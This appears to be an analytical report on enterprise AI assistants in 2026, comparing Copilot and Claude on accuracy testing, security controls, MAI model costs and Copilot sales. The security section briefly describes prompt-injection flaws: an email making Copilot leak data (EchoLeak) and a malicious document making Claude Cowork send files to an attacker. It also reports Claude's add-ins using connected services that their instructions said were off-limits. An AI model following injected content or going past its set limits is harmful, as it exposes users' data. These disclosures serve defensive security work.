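A test needs more tasks than most people expect. If a product gets 80 of 100 tasks right, its true success rate on similar tasks could easily be somewhat higher or lower. The usual 95% margin of error is

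1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.078,

or about 8 percentage points either way. A comparison has two such uncertain scores. If the products did separate sets of 100 tasks, the margin for the difference between them would be

1.96 × √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.111,

or about 11 points. A five-point lead, such as 80% against 75%, would therefore show very little. To have a good chance (80%) of detecting a real difference of that size, testers would need about 1,100 tasks for each product.

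Giving both products the same tasks reduces noise, because tasks that both get right or both get wrong no longer add any. Suppose Copilot alone succeeds on 10 of the 100 tasks, Claude alone succeeds on 5, and both succeed or both fail on the rest. Copilot again leads by five points. But if the products were equally good, each of those 15 tasks would be like a coin toss, and 15 tosses split 10 to 5 or more unevenly about 30% of the time. Repeating every task ten times would make each task's result more reliable, but it would be less informative than testing 1,000 different tasks, since the 100 tasks might still happen to suit one product.

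For a company choosing between Copilot and Claude, testing both on a hundred of its own tasks would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one SEI found between Copilot's Auto setting and the best models. The test doesn't need to detect a five-point difference, because few employees would notice one. If neither product is clearly better, the company can reasonably choose on security or price.

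## Whether Claude lacks the security controls that Copilot has

Andreou's charge that Claude lacked the proper security integrations is better supported than his charge about accuracy. In July 2026, a company could use Microsoft's security software to stop Copilot from reading a confidential document, but the software could not stop Claude from reading it once an employee had it open. But Claude already connected to many other security products, and Anthropic now offers a control that works with Microsoft's confidentiality labels.

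In April, Office 365 for IT Pros predicted that Microsoft would ask customers why they would buy an add-on that offered only access to their Microsoft 365 data, when Copilot came with auditing and control over confidential material. It considered these good arguments.

### The controls a large company expects

Some controls act before an assistant reads anything. Sign-in rules check who the employee is, often with a second proof such as a code on a phone, and may block personal laptops. File permissions determine which documents that employee can open. A sensitivity label, such as "Highly Confidential", stays attached to a file and can also encrypt it. Data-loss prevention (DLP) rules stop people from sending or using sensitive content in ways the company forbids.

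Other controls are used afterwards. An audit log records who did what and when. Legal retention preserves messages and files that a court or regulator may ask for, even if an employee deletes them. Many companies also have to know which country a supplier processes their data in, because laws and contracts can restrict the location.

Microsoft provides these controls mainly through Entra, which handles identity, and Purview, which handles labels, data-loss rules, auditing and legal searches. Microsoft's E7 bundle includes many of them. A company that has spent years setting them up wants its AI assistant to follow the same rules.

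### One contract in two assistants

Suppose a lawyer opens a supplier's contract in Word and asks for a summary. The contract has the label "Highly Confidential".

With Copilot, the lawyer has already signed in with a work account, and Microsoft has checked that the lawyer may open the file. Purview then applies any rule the company has made about the label. If the rule forbids AI use of such files, Copilot does not process the contract and the lawyer gets an error message. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) explains that the company can now put a link to its own policy in that message. If no rule applies, Copilot sends the text to a model and returns the summary. Purview keeps a record that the company can search.

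With Claude's add-in, Microsoft still checks that the lawyer is allowed to open the contract. But the lawyer signs in to the add-in separately, usually with a Claude account, and the text goes to Anthropic. Pluto Security, a firm that sells help with adopting AI tools safely, examined this traffic in mid-2026. It put five marker values in a Word document and asked Claude to multiply 47 by 23. All five values left the computer with the question, because the Word add-in sent the whole document with every request. The Excel and PowerPoint add-ins first sent only details such as sheet names, then fetched the content when a request needed it.

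This makes little difference for a summary, since the model has to read the contract anyway, but it matters when someone has a confidential document open and asks about something else. Anthropic told Pluto that the add-ins were working as designed.

The company can now try to stop Claude from reading the contract at all. According to Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available*, administrators can choose Purview labels for files and email that Claude should not read, in both the add-ins and its Microsoft 365 connector. Anthropic offers this on a "best-effort basis", so the block is not guaranteed to work.

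Anthropic normally deletes the request and Claude's answer from its servers within 30 days. The lawyer's browser keeps its own copy of the chat, and clearing that copy does not delete Anthropic's.

### The controls compared

The best side-by-side comparison from around the time of the sales meeting is *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT*, by McDowell, a consultant who reviews companies' Purview settings. Most of the Copilot entries below come from it, and most of the Claude entries from Anthropic's documentation. The dates show when each entry was current.

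| Control | Copilot | Claude's Office add-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Work account through Entra (2026) | Claude account, or Entra and a cloud service the company chooses (late 2026) |
| File permissions | Only what the employee may open (2026) | The same, for open files and those the connector fetches (April 2026) |
| Sensitivity labels | Copilot follows them (June 2026) | Administrators can block chosen labels, on a best-effort basis (late 2026) |
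| Data-loss rules | Can block use of a file (June 2026) | None through Purview's Claude connector (May 2026) |
| Records of use | Purview audit log (June 2026) | Compliance API or the company's own collector, but not Claude's audit log (late 2026) |
| Legal retention | Purview can preserve and search chats (June 2026) | Deletion within 30 days, with exceptions; custom retention settings do not apply (late 2026) |
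| Place of processing | Within the EU for European customers using Microsoft-run models (November 2026) | Anthropic's servers, or a cloud service the company chooses (late 2026) |

Andreou's charge was strongest on controls that prevent leaks. In May 2026 Microsoft listed 11 Purview capabilities and marked only two as available for Claude: auditing and a dashboard of how employees use AI. Data-loss rules, labels and legal searches were missing. The connector, which McDowell called "a camera, not a lock," was still in preview and copied conversations into Purview about a day after they took place.

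But Claude's score was low partly because of choices Microsoft and Anthropic had made about this connector. ChatGPT Enterprise, which also runs outside Microsoft 365, had eight of the 11 capabilities, including legal searches and retention. Purview is Microsoft's product, so Microsoft had some say in how well it worked with Claude and could help to add the missing integrations that its salespeople might point out to customers.

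Customers could also use other companies' security software. In May, Anthropic announced integrations from 28 providers, including CrowdStrike, Okta and Netskope, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic adds 28 security and compliance integrations for Claude* (2026). The claim that "Claude lacks security integrations" was therefore already false as a general statement two months before the meeting. It was closer to the truth for the Office add-ins, whose activity was missing from some of the records that security teams rely on.

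TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Claude Now Connects Microsoft Excel, PowerPoint Workflows* reported that Anthropic left the add-ins out of its audit logs, its data exports and the Compliance API, which lets a company's security software retrieve records of Claude use. Pluto found that the audit logs and the Compliance API still left out the add-ins after their full release in May, and wrote that neither Microsoft nor Anthropic recorded the traffic.

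That claim was too strong for companies that sent records of Claude's use to their own monitoring systems, an option Anthropic had announced with the full release. Setting this up takes some work, and Anthropic warns that many ready-made logging services reject data sent from a browser, which is how the add-ins send it. The records also normally leave out the text of Claude's replies.

Anthropic has since added the add-ins' sessions to the Compliance API for Enterprise customers who use it. It is unclear whether this change and label blocking came before or after the sales meeting. The add-ins are still missing from Claude's own audit logs and exports, so a company that must keep every AI conversation for years would have to arrange that itself.

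Claude's Microsoft 365 connector is better integrated than the add-ins because its requests go through Microsoft's systems. AdminDroid, which makes tools for Microsoft 365 administrators, explains that a company can limit the connector to certain employees and that Purview logs each request for a file. The log would show that Claude fetched the contract for the lawyer, but not what the lawyer asked about it.

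If a company runs the add-ins through a cloud service instead of a Claude account, Anthropic requires Entra for administrators' approval and for identifying users. Using a cloud service gives the company closer control over its data and lets it use a supplier it has already vetted, but the four add-ins can no longer share a conversation, which is one of their main attractions.

Data-loss rules can still protect against some uses of Claude without the connector. McDowell describes Purview settings that block an employee from pasting data such as card numbers into Claude's website. These settings would probably not catch use of the Word add-in, since the employee pastes nothing. A filter on the company's network might catch it, but not on a laptop using a different network.

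Microsoft was also still extending its controls to its own products. It introduced data-loss rules for Copilot's chat in March 2025 and later extended them to Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps*. Hoitingh (2026), in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*, lists their extension to Copilot Cowork among the autumn's changes. At the time of the sales meeting, Cowork, Microsoft's most ambitious office agent, probably lacked one of the controls that set Copilot apart from Claude.

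### When Claude runs inside Copilot

An employee who picks Claude from Copilot's menu gets Microsoft's controls. Purview checks the contract's label before Copilot sends the text to any company's model. The security criticism therefore makes sense only if it is about Claude as a separate product, which is another reason to think Andreou was comparing products.

Anthropic still processes the data, and the terms have changed several times. On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a subprocessor, which put Claude in Copilot under Microsoft's data-protection terms instead of Anthropic's. Microsoft also extended to Claude its commitment to protect customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output. Lamanna (2026) writes in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that customers' data is not used to train the underlying models.

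Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most business customers that January. It left Claude off in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Government customers could not use Claude at all because it did not yet have the security certification the US government requires.

The main reason for the European exception was where Anthropic processed the data. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is a commitment to store and process the data of customers in the EU and EFTA there, with some exceptions. It did not cover Claude. Directions on Microsoft (2026) explained that when Copilot used Claude, it sent data from Azure to Amazon's or Google's data centres, mainly in the United States. It also warned that Anthropic's status as a subprocessor might not satisfy some companies subject to European privacy law. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable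 Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) had also named American processing as the likely reason. The UK is not part of the EU Data Boundary, but Microsoft also excluded Claude from its separate promises to process some customers' data in their own country.

In April Microsoft complicated the exception by adding a second setting, only for these regions, that covered Claude in the Office apps. Microsoft turned it on by default for organisations that had opened their Microsoft 365 account after 25 March 2026, and told older customers to check its notices to administrators for their default. Everywan's *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot* points out that two neighbouring companies could have different settings just because one opened its account in February and the other in April. It was also unclear whether the setting had any effect in a company that had not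 approved Anthropic as a subprocessor.

Microsoft is now ending the exception. In November it promised to bring Claude in Copilot inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026. According to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), on 9 December Microsoft will turn Claude on for EU and EFTA customers who have made no choice and retire the second setting. Claude will stay off for companies that have explicitly turned it off. The default could change before the processing has moved, so a company that needs its data to stay in Europe should check with Microsoft first.

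British companies will get the new default on the same day and will be opted in unless they decline, but their data processing will not move to Europe. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that Anthropic will process their data in the United States.

Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have different terms. They are off by default everywhere, and if an administrator turns them on, Anthropic's contract covers the data instead of Microsoft's. Anthropic then keeps most requests and answers for up to 30 days. If its automated checks flag a possible breach of its rules, it can keep the content for up to two years and the scores from those checks for up to seven years, according to Everywan's summary of Microsoft's documentation from July. Anthropic does not train on the retained data without the customer's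 express permission.

Microsoft had restricted its own employees' use of Fable in June because of the retention requirement, which gives some weight to the company's concern about confidential data. But the requirement applies to particular models, and a customer who turns on Fable inside Copilot accepts it too.

### Security flaws in both products

The most serious publicly known flaw in Copilot is probably EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An outsider could have used an email to make Copilot reveal information from the recipient's messages and files, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers about five months after Aim reported it, and said no customers had been affected.

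Early in 2026 one of Copilot's controls failed. Copilot's chat summarised emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders even when they had a confidential label and a data-loss prevention rule should have stopped it. Microsoft noticed the problem in January and began rolling out a fix in February. Users saw only summaries of emails they could already open, so this was much less serious than a leak to outsiders. It was still embarrassing, because Microsoft sells Copilot on its respect for such labels.

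Claude's agent products have also had security flaws. In January 2026, within days of Claude Cowork's release, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a malicious document could cause Cowork to send a user's files to an attacker. A researcher had reported the underlying weakness in another Claude product the previous autumn, and Anthropic had not fully addressed it when it released Cowork. Anthropic had described Cowork as an early preview and warned users about this kind of attack.

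Pluto's other finding about the Office add-ins was less serious. Anthropic had instructed Claude in Excel and PowerPoint that it could not send messages or use outside services. But if the user had connected Slack or Google Calendar to the same Claude account, the add-ins had access to them too, and Claude would use them after one follow-up question. Anthropic said the instructions were product guidance, not a security control. Administrators should therefore assume that the add-ins can use any service an employee connects to Claude.

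These cases don't show which product is safer. Copilot has been on sale for longer than Claude Cowork, and the number of published flaws depends heavily on how hard researchers have looked. Microsoft and Anthropic were each slow to fix at least one serious problem.

### What an assistant can reach

EchoLeak was dangerous because Copilot was so well integrated. An assistant that can search an employee's mailbox and files is more useful than one that reads a single document, but an attacker who misleads it can also extract more data. Claude's Office add-ins, used alone, can read only the files that are open and the current email or calendar event, so a flaw in them would usually expose less than a similar flaw in Copilot. A company loses much of that protection if it also connects Claude to Microsoft 365, Slack and Google Drive.

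If the lawyer has no permission to open the board's salary files, good controls should stop Copilot from revealing them through the lawyer's account, even if someone tricks it. But many companies have given far more people access to their folders than they intended. An assistant that respects those permissions will still find a salary file that the lawyer could always have opened but would never have come across.

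Labels also protect only the files that have them. Microsoft plans a Purview control that would keep Copilot Cowork from using unlabelled files and emails that Purview has already classified as sensitive. It expects to release the control in January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). Until then, a company that has bought every Microsoft control but labelled few of its contracts may be less protected in Cowork than it thinks.

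A customer can test much of this without relying on either company's salespeople. An administrator could write a fake contract with a distinctive phrase in the last paragraph, label it confidential, and ask both assistants to summarise it. If either does, the administrator should find out which rule failed to stop it and check whether the request appears in the customer's logs.

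## Whether Microsoft's own models cost less for the same work

Microsoft's MAI models are far cheaper to use than the top Claude models, and they may be good enough for routine work. But nearly all the evidence comes from Microsoft, and most of it is about programming, not office work. Microsoft also keeps much of the saving, because Copilot customers mostly pay a fixed price per seat.

### MAI-Thinking-1

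The Next Web reports that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing frontier AI on its own until late 2025. In June 2026, Microsoft presented seven models of its own. The flagship was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model uses only 35 billion of them, or about 3.5%, for each token. According to Lockwood's notes on the technical report, it has 512 specialised parts, called experts, and only eight of them process each token. This makes it much cheaper to run than a model of the same size that uses every parameter for every token.

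Microsoft trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens, using 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Its engineers then turned copies of the base model into specialists and trained a single model on the specialists' answers, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*. They did not use distillation, the common shortcut of training on answers from other companies' models. Microsoft concedes that this is faster, but argues that a model trained that way is tied to the design of the model it learned from and adapts poorly to new situations.

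Microsoft says MAI-Thinking-1 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. For more general work, professional raters from the company Surge preferred MAI-Thinking-1's answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared answers to 1,276 tasks without knowing which model had written them.

Elsewhere, Microsoft writes that the raters put the model at parity with Sonnet 4.6, not ahead of it. Microsoft also reports a score of 95.9% there on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, compared with 97.0% in the announcement. The two pages may describe different versions of the model. It is safer to conclude that MAI-Thinking-1 was about as good as Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model. Opus 4.6 was already a generation old in June, according to IT之家's *微软自研AI模型MAI开始接手Office应用 逐步替代OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026).

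### Prices

AI suppliers usually quote separate prices for the tokens a customer sends (input) and the tokens the model writes (output). LLMReference's *MAI-Thinking-1 on Microsoft Foundry* lists the price of MAI-Thinking-1, and InternetUA's *Менше витрат на ШІ. Microsoft замінює ChatGPT і Claude власними моделями* (2026) gives July prices for three competing models, including one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The last column shows what a hypothetical task with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost on each model.

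| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Invented task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $0.25 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | $2 | $8 | $0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.013 |

For this task, MAI-Thinking-1 would cost less than a fifth as much as Fable 5 but about six times as much as DeepSeek's model.

The last column assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. A model that reasons at length can cost more per task than one with a higher price per token. The testing firm Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by measuring the average cost of a task. According to the firm's figures, quoted in *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 cost $2.03 per task at its maximum setting and scored one point higher than Fable 5, which cost $2.75. Some customers could therefore cut their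 Claude bill by switching to another Claude model.

Comparable independent figures for MAI models are hard to find. In *MAI Code 2 Flash*, TrustList reports that it looked for an independent test of one of the newer models and found none.

### When a cheaper model saves money

The price of an attempt is only part of what a task costs, because someone has to fix the failures. A simple formula includes both:

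cost per task = price per attempt + (1 − success rate) × cost of fixing a failure

Take two invented models. The expensive one charges $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, while the cheap one charges $0.05 and succeeds 90% of the time. Which is the better buy depends on the cost of fixing a failure:

| Cost of fixing a failure | Expensive model, per task | Cheap model, per task |
|---|---|---|
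| $2 | $0.60 | $0.25 |
| $9 | $0.95 | $0.95 |
| $40 | $2.50 | $4.05 |

The break-even point is the difference in price divided by the difference in success rate, or $0.45 ÷ 0.05 = $9. The cheaper model saves money only if fixing a failure costs less than $9, which is nine minutes of work for an employee who costs the company $60 an hour. Rewording a clumsy email takes less time than that, but finding a wrong assumption in a budget could easily take longer.

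The formula also assumes that someone notices the failure. If nobody does, the cost is the loss the mistake causes, such as from an underpriced contract. This is a serious problem in spreadsheets, where wrong numbers can still look tidy. An employee who has to check every answer also spends time on the correct ones. If each check costs $5, the two invented models cost $5.50 and $5.05 per answer before any repairs, and the tenfold difference in price hardly matters.

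If software can detect failures, a company can do better than with either model alone by trying the cheap model first and paying for the expensive one only after a failure. With the invented figures, that costs $0.05 + 0.10 × $0.50 = $0.10 per task on average, and no more tasks would fail than with the expensive model alone. Programmers can often work this way because they have automatic tests for their code, but few people have such tests for memos.

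### The newer coding models

Microsoft announced seven more models in November 2026, including MAI Code 2. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price, and 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price. *微软编程 AI 模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site DoNews, gives Microsoft's figures for the average cost per task as $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5.

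If "performance" means the share of tasks a model completes, then at 96% of Opus's performance, MAI Code 2's completion rate is at most four percentage points lower. It saves about $6 per task, so the formula gives a rough break-even cost of at least $6 ÷ 0.04 = $150 per failure. Few mistakes in routine programming take $150 worth of time to fix, so MAI Code 2 would usually be the better buy.

The case for MAI Code 2 is much weaker against GPT-6.1 Sol. The saving is 45 cents and the gap is at most two points, so the break-even cost could be as low as $23, which many programmers earn in less than half an hour. A customer could also save 88% by switching from Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, without using a Microsoft model. Microsoft's claim of "5% of the price" depends heavily on comparing MAI Code 2 with a very expensive competitor.

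An average over several benchmarks can also hide a weakness. A model that matched its rival on three tests and scored 16% lower on a fourth would still average about 96% of the rival's score. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, points to a "cliff" on SWE-Atlas, a coding benchmark. A company whose work resembles the tasks a model does badly would need more repairs than the average suggests.

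Microsoft calculated the cost of the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash at a promotional price, which is half the normal one. On that basis, DoNews reports an average of $0.052 per task, which is 65% of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 20% of the cost of Claude Haiku 5.5. If the cost doubles when the promotion ends, Flash will cost about 30% more than GPT-6 Luna but still much less than Haiku.

Microsoft reports that Flash passed 61.0% of the tasks on three coding benchmarks, while GPT-6 Luna passed 55.1%. By the formula, that lead would justify Flash's higher price if a failure costs more than about 40 cents to fix.

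Microsoft designed both models for programmers, as Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) explains. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well an MAI model would edit a contract or build a financial forecast. But Microsoft has used its coding models as a starting point for office work.

### The switch in Excel and Outlook

When Bloomberg reported on 7 July 2026 that Microsoft was using MAI models for some Excel and Outlook requests, the change was still small. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) calls it "chipping away" at Microsoft's reliance on its partners. Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* reports that the MAI models were handling tens of thousands of prompts a week, while Copilot as a whole processed millions.

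Based on those round numbers, the share was below 5%. It was probably far smaller, since Copilot already had 15 million seats in January and most users presumably send more than one prompt a week. So Microsoft was still running nearly all of Copilot on other companies' models when its executives promoted cheaper models to the sales staff.

Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) described the Excel model two weeks later. Microsoft's engineers had further trained MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small programming model from June, on spreadsheet tasks. The model attempted a task with Excel's tools, a grader scored the result, and the training software adjusted the model to make high-scoring results more likely. Microsoft says users' feedback showed that the model was "on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks".

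That is useful evidence, because it comes from people doing their own work. But users can only complain about mistakes they notice, and common tasks are often easy. Microsoft also doesn't say whether the two models received equally difficult requests. If Copilot sent the harder ones to GPT-5.6, equal feedback would not mean equal ability. The comparison leaves out Claude, so it cannot support Andreou's claim that Claude was less accurate.

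On the same day, 23 July, Nadella set out a plan to use MAI models more widely. ITPro quoted him in its headline as saying *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’*. For Excel, at least, Microsoft's own post claimed only that its model was equally good at common tasks.

The Excel model also runs on Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips. Microsoft was short of computing power, so this could be as valuable as the lower cost of each request. Microsoft can use the older chips for simple spreadsheet work and the newest ones for Azure customers or larger models.

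Microsoft has since moved more features to its own models. Suleyman wrote in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (29 July 2026) that MAI models were saving 50% to 90% of chip costs "in many cases", and that an MAI image model in PowerPoint had cut those costs by up to 84% compared with OpenAI's. The 84% was the best case, and it applies to making images, not writing slide text. In November Microsoft introduced MAI Work Flash, a version of MAI Code 2 Flash adapted for Microsoft 365, according to TrustList. It is unclear what share of Copilot's requests MAI models now handle.

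### Microsoft's bill for Claude

So far the MAI models have not reduced Microsoft's Anthropic bill, which Suleyman wants to eliminate. By October 2026 Claude was costing Microsoft more than $2 billion a year in Copilot alone. That cost had risen partly because Copilot had more users, but annual spending on Claude per user had also roughly doubled since January, from about $33 to about $67.

Microsoft's shift that autumn from Claude to OpenAI's models avoids a fee, but the OpenAI models still take up chips that Microsoft could use for something else. A smaller MAI model can therefore save money compared with GPT too.

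The OpenAI terms also help explain why Microsoft trains its own models. IT之家 writes that Microsoft's cheap access to OpenAI's newest technology is running out, and that Suleyman's team wants to ensure Microsoft never has to accept whatever price the leading labs ask. MAI could therefore be worth the investment even if it saves little money this year, because it strengthens Microsoft's position in the next negotiation.

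Microsoft has also tried to limit what its own staff spend on AI. "Many, many people in our organisation are spending millions of dollars" on tokens, Suleyman said in the interview quoted by The Next Web. According to Tunguz, an investor who cites Windows Central, Microsoft cancelled Claude Code licences in the division that makes Windows, Microsoft 365 and Surface after engineers' use exceeded the budget, and moved the engineers to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. In October, The Information reported that Microsoft and Meta were working to wean their staff off Claude.

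The cancelled licences show that price was a problem even for one of the world's richest companies. They don't show that Claude Code was a poor tool, since engineers rarely use up the budget for a tool they dislike. Those engineers may still use Claude through GitHub Copilot, which also offers Anthropic's models.

### The Unilever example

At the July meeting, Nadella gave the example of Unilever, which was projected to save $300 million by switching to a cheaper "Microsoft version" of an AI model, according to PYMNTS. The article names neither model and gives no period for the saving. The figure is a projection rather than a measured saving, and it reached the press through Microsoft, not Unilever.

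Nadella gave more detail about a Unilever project in December, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft CEO Urges Companies to Match AI Resources to Task Value*. Microsoft and Unilever built a system for handling transaction claims. They first used a frontier model to set a standard and recorded how it did the work. They then tuned an open-weight model, one whose parameters developers can download, until it came close to that standard. Nadella said this cost less and left Unilever in control of its intellectual property.

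This is probably the project behind the $300 million. If it is, the replacement may not have been an MAI model, since Nadella described it only as open-weight. "Microsoft version" could then mean a model that Microsoft helped tune and hosted on its cloud. The example would still support Nadella's advice to use cheaper models for routine work, but it would provide little evidence about the quality of Microsoft's own models.

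The projected saving of $300 million also seems too large to come from one year's AI costs alone. It would be about 15% of what Microsoft was paying per year for Claude across all of Copilot, with its 30 million users, and it would be surprising if one company's claims system used that much AI. At the prices in Microsoft's coding comparison, Unilever would have to move 50 million tasks from Opus 5.5 to MAI Code 2 to save as much. The projection more likely covers several years or includes other savings, such as staff time. A customer who hears the figure from a salesperson should ask what period and savings it covers.

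### Tuned models

Microsoft reports large savings at other companies that tuned MAI models for one kind of work. At its June conference, it said that a model tuned for the consulting firm McKinsey beat GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). Several more customers give statements in Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*. AT&T says its version of MAI Code 2 Flash is 50 times cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol for standard analysis of its 5G network, and does the job better.

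A small model could plausibly beat a much larger one at a narrow task after training on thousands of examples. But Microsoft chose which customers to quote, and companies whose tuning failed are unlikely to appear on its website.

Woven by Toyota, which develops software for cars, tuned MAI Code 2 Flash to correct code that broke an industry safety standard. It found that the tuned model got 44% of the cases right in which a frontier model's correction had needed human rework. Because the frontier model had failed in all of those cases, the comparison could only favour Microsoft's model. To know which model was better overall, Woven by Toyota would also have to count the cases that only the frontier model got right.

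Optimizely, a software company, reports that its tuned model costs about a fifteenth as much as GPT-6.1 Sol "per successful result". That measure is better than the price per attempt because it includes the cost of retries, but it leaves out the employee's time. The two invented models cost $0.53 and $0.06 per success, so the cheaper one looks about nine times better by this measure, even if each failure costs $40 to fix.

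Tuning also costs money. The company has to collect examples, write tests and pay engineers, and it may have to repeat some of this when its work changes. If tuning cost $500,000 and saved 45 cents per task, the company would need about 1.1 million tasks to recover the money. AT&T may well have that many, but a law firm with 200 employees probably does not.

### Who keeps the savings

A company that builds its own software on Foundry and pays by the token saves money directly when it chooses a cheaper model. A company that tunes a model also saves money, once it has recovered the cost of tuning. Nadella's argument about price is strongest for these customers.

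A company that buys Copilot seats pays $30 per user even when Copilot uses a cheaper model, and Microsoft's post about Excel describes a lower cost of deployment "for Microsoft".

The fixed price also splits the costs in the formula, so that Microsoft pays for the attempt and the customer pays to fix the failures. In the example with the invented models, where a failure costs $2 to fix, switching to the cheap model reduces the total cost of a task from $0.60 to $0.25, so it is the sensible choice overall. But Microsoft saves 45 cents per task, while the customer's repair costs rise from 10 cents to 20.

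Customers lose nothing if Copilot uses the cheaper model only where it is just as reliable, and Lamanna's teams say they designed the router to work that way. Microsoft also has a reason to be careful, because customers who notice worse answers can pick another model or cancel. It could also share the savings, for example by allowing heavier use or by lowering the price of Copilot Cowork, which now charges by usage.

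Microsoft's payments for Claude come to about $5.50 per Copilot user per month. Even if it replaced Claude completely, spent nothing on running the replacement and passed the whole saving on to customers, the price of a $30 seat would fall by less than a fifth. A large customer could still ask for part of that saving when it renews its contract, in return for leaving its employees on Auto.

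## What customers have bought, and whether the pitch has worked

Copilot sold far better in 2026 than in earlier years, but most of the growth Microsoft has disclosed came before the July sales meeting. The company gave no new total for Copilot seats on its October earnings call, and its earnings reports don't show how often it wins customers who are also considering Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. In November, Microsoft's internal data reportedly showed Claude making little headway inside Office. The sales pitch could explain that, but so could several other changes that year.

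### Copilot before the meeting

In May 2026 about 20 million of Microsoft 365's 450 million users, fewer than 4.5%, paid for Copilot, Kahn reported. A quarter of them had joined in the first four months of the year. Keirstead, the UBS analyst, told Kahn that more of Microsoft's customers were seeing Copilot's value, but he did not think the share who paid was high enough "to satisfy Wall Street".

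Microsoft's sales incentives had been part of the problem, and Althoff told Kahn, "We got that wrong." The company had rewarded salespeople for promoting both the basic and premium versions of workplace Copilot, although only the premium version gave businesses what they wanted.

Microsoft had also struggled to sell AI agents. The Information reported in late 2025 that several Microsoft divisions had lowered their sales growth targets for certain AI products after many salespeople missed their goals in the fiscal year that ended that June. Its sources were two salespeople in the Azure unit, who said Microsoft rarely lowered quotas for specific products. Microsoft denied the report and said it had not lowered its aggregate sales quotas for AI products. Both accounts could be true, because a company can lower the target for one product without lowering the total. If so, a salesperson who now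 beats a target for AI agents may be doing so only because the target was lowered.

A company can also pay for seats that few employees use. Early in 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal sources, that Copilot's growth was stagnating and in some respects reversing. Microsoft disputed this in a statement quoted in TechFinitive's *Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced*. It said that it had 15 million paid seats, "more than 2x some of our closest competitors", and that usage had grown more than tenfold in a year. It did not name the competitors. In March, Fortune (2026) reported Microsoft's claim that daily active use was up tenfold and paid seats had grown by more than 160%.

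Tenfold growth is little guide to how many people use Copilot unless Microsoft also gives the starting number. The only absolute estimate is that 20% to 30% of paying users open Copilot in a given week, according to an unnamed industry report cited in Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11* (2026). With 20 million seats, that would be 4 to 6 million people. The estimate deserves little weight without a sample or a sponsor, but Microsoft could easily correct it by publishing the real number.

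### Sales and use since July

Microsoft disclosed the following paid Copilot seat counts in 2026. The shares are calculated from the 450 million Microsoft 365 seats reported early in the year.

| Date of the figure | Paid Copilot seats | Share of Microsoft 365 seats |
|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million | 3.3% |
| May | 20 million | 4.4% |
| 29 July | More than 30 million | At least 6.7% |
| 28 October | No new total | |

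Nadella announced the largest increase, to 30 million seats, on the July call, two weeks after the sales meeting. The call covered the quarter that ended on 30 June, before the meeting. According to Millward, Microsoft said it had added more than twice as many seats in that quarter as in the previous one. Copilot's sales were therefore already accelerating when Andreou told the sales force how to compare it with Claude.

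In October, Microsoft reported its first full set of results after the meeting. According to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Nadella did not give a seat total, but said that daily users of Copilot had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. He also said that the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats had grown more than eightfold in a year, and that thousands of organisations had bought the E7 bundle. Hood said the bundle had millions of paid seats.

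Volkswagen had announced a week earlier that it planned to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees, according to the transcript in 东方财富网's *微软财报会实录* (2026). Nadella also named Hitachi and the British tax authority among the customers with more than 50,000 seats. He didn't say which other assistants these customers had considered.

The rise in daily users is the best sign that Copilot has become more useful, since people have to choose to open it. It is weaker evidence that the sales pitch worked, because many of the new daily users probably work for companies that signed contracts before the meeting. Companies had bought at least ten million seats in the months before the quarter began, and large employers take time to roll out new software.

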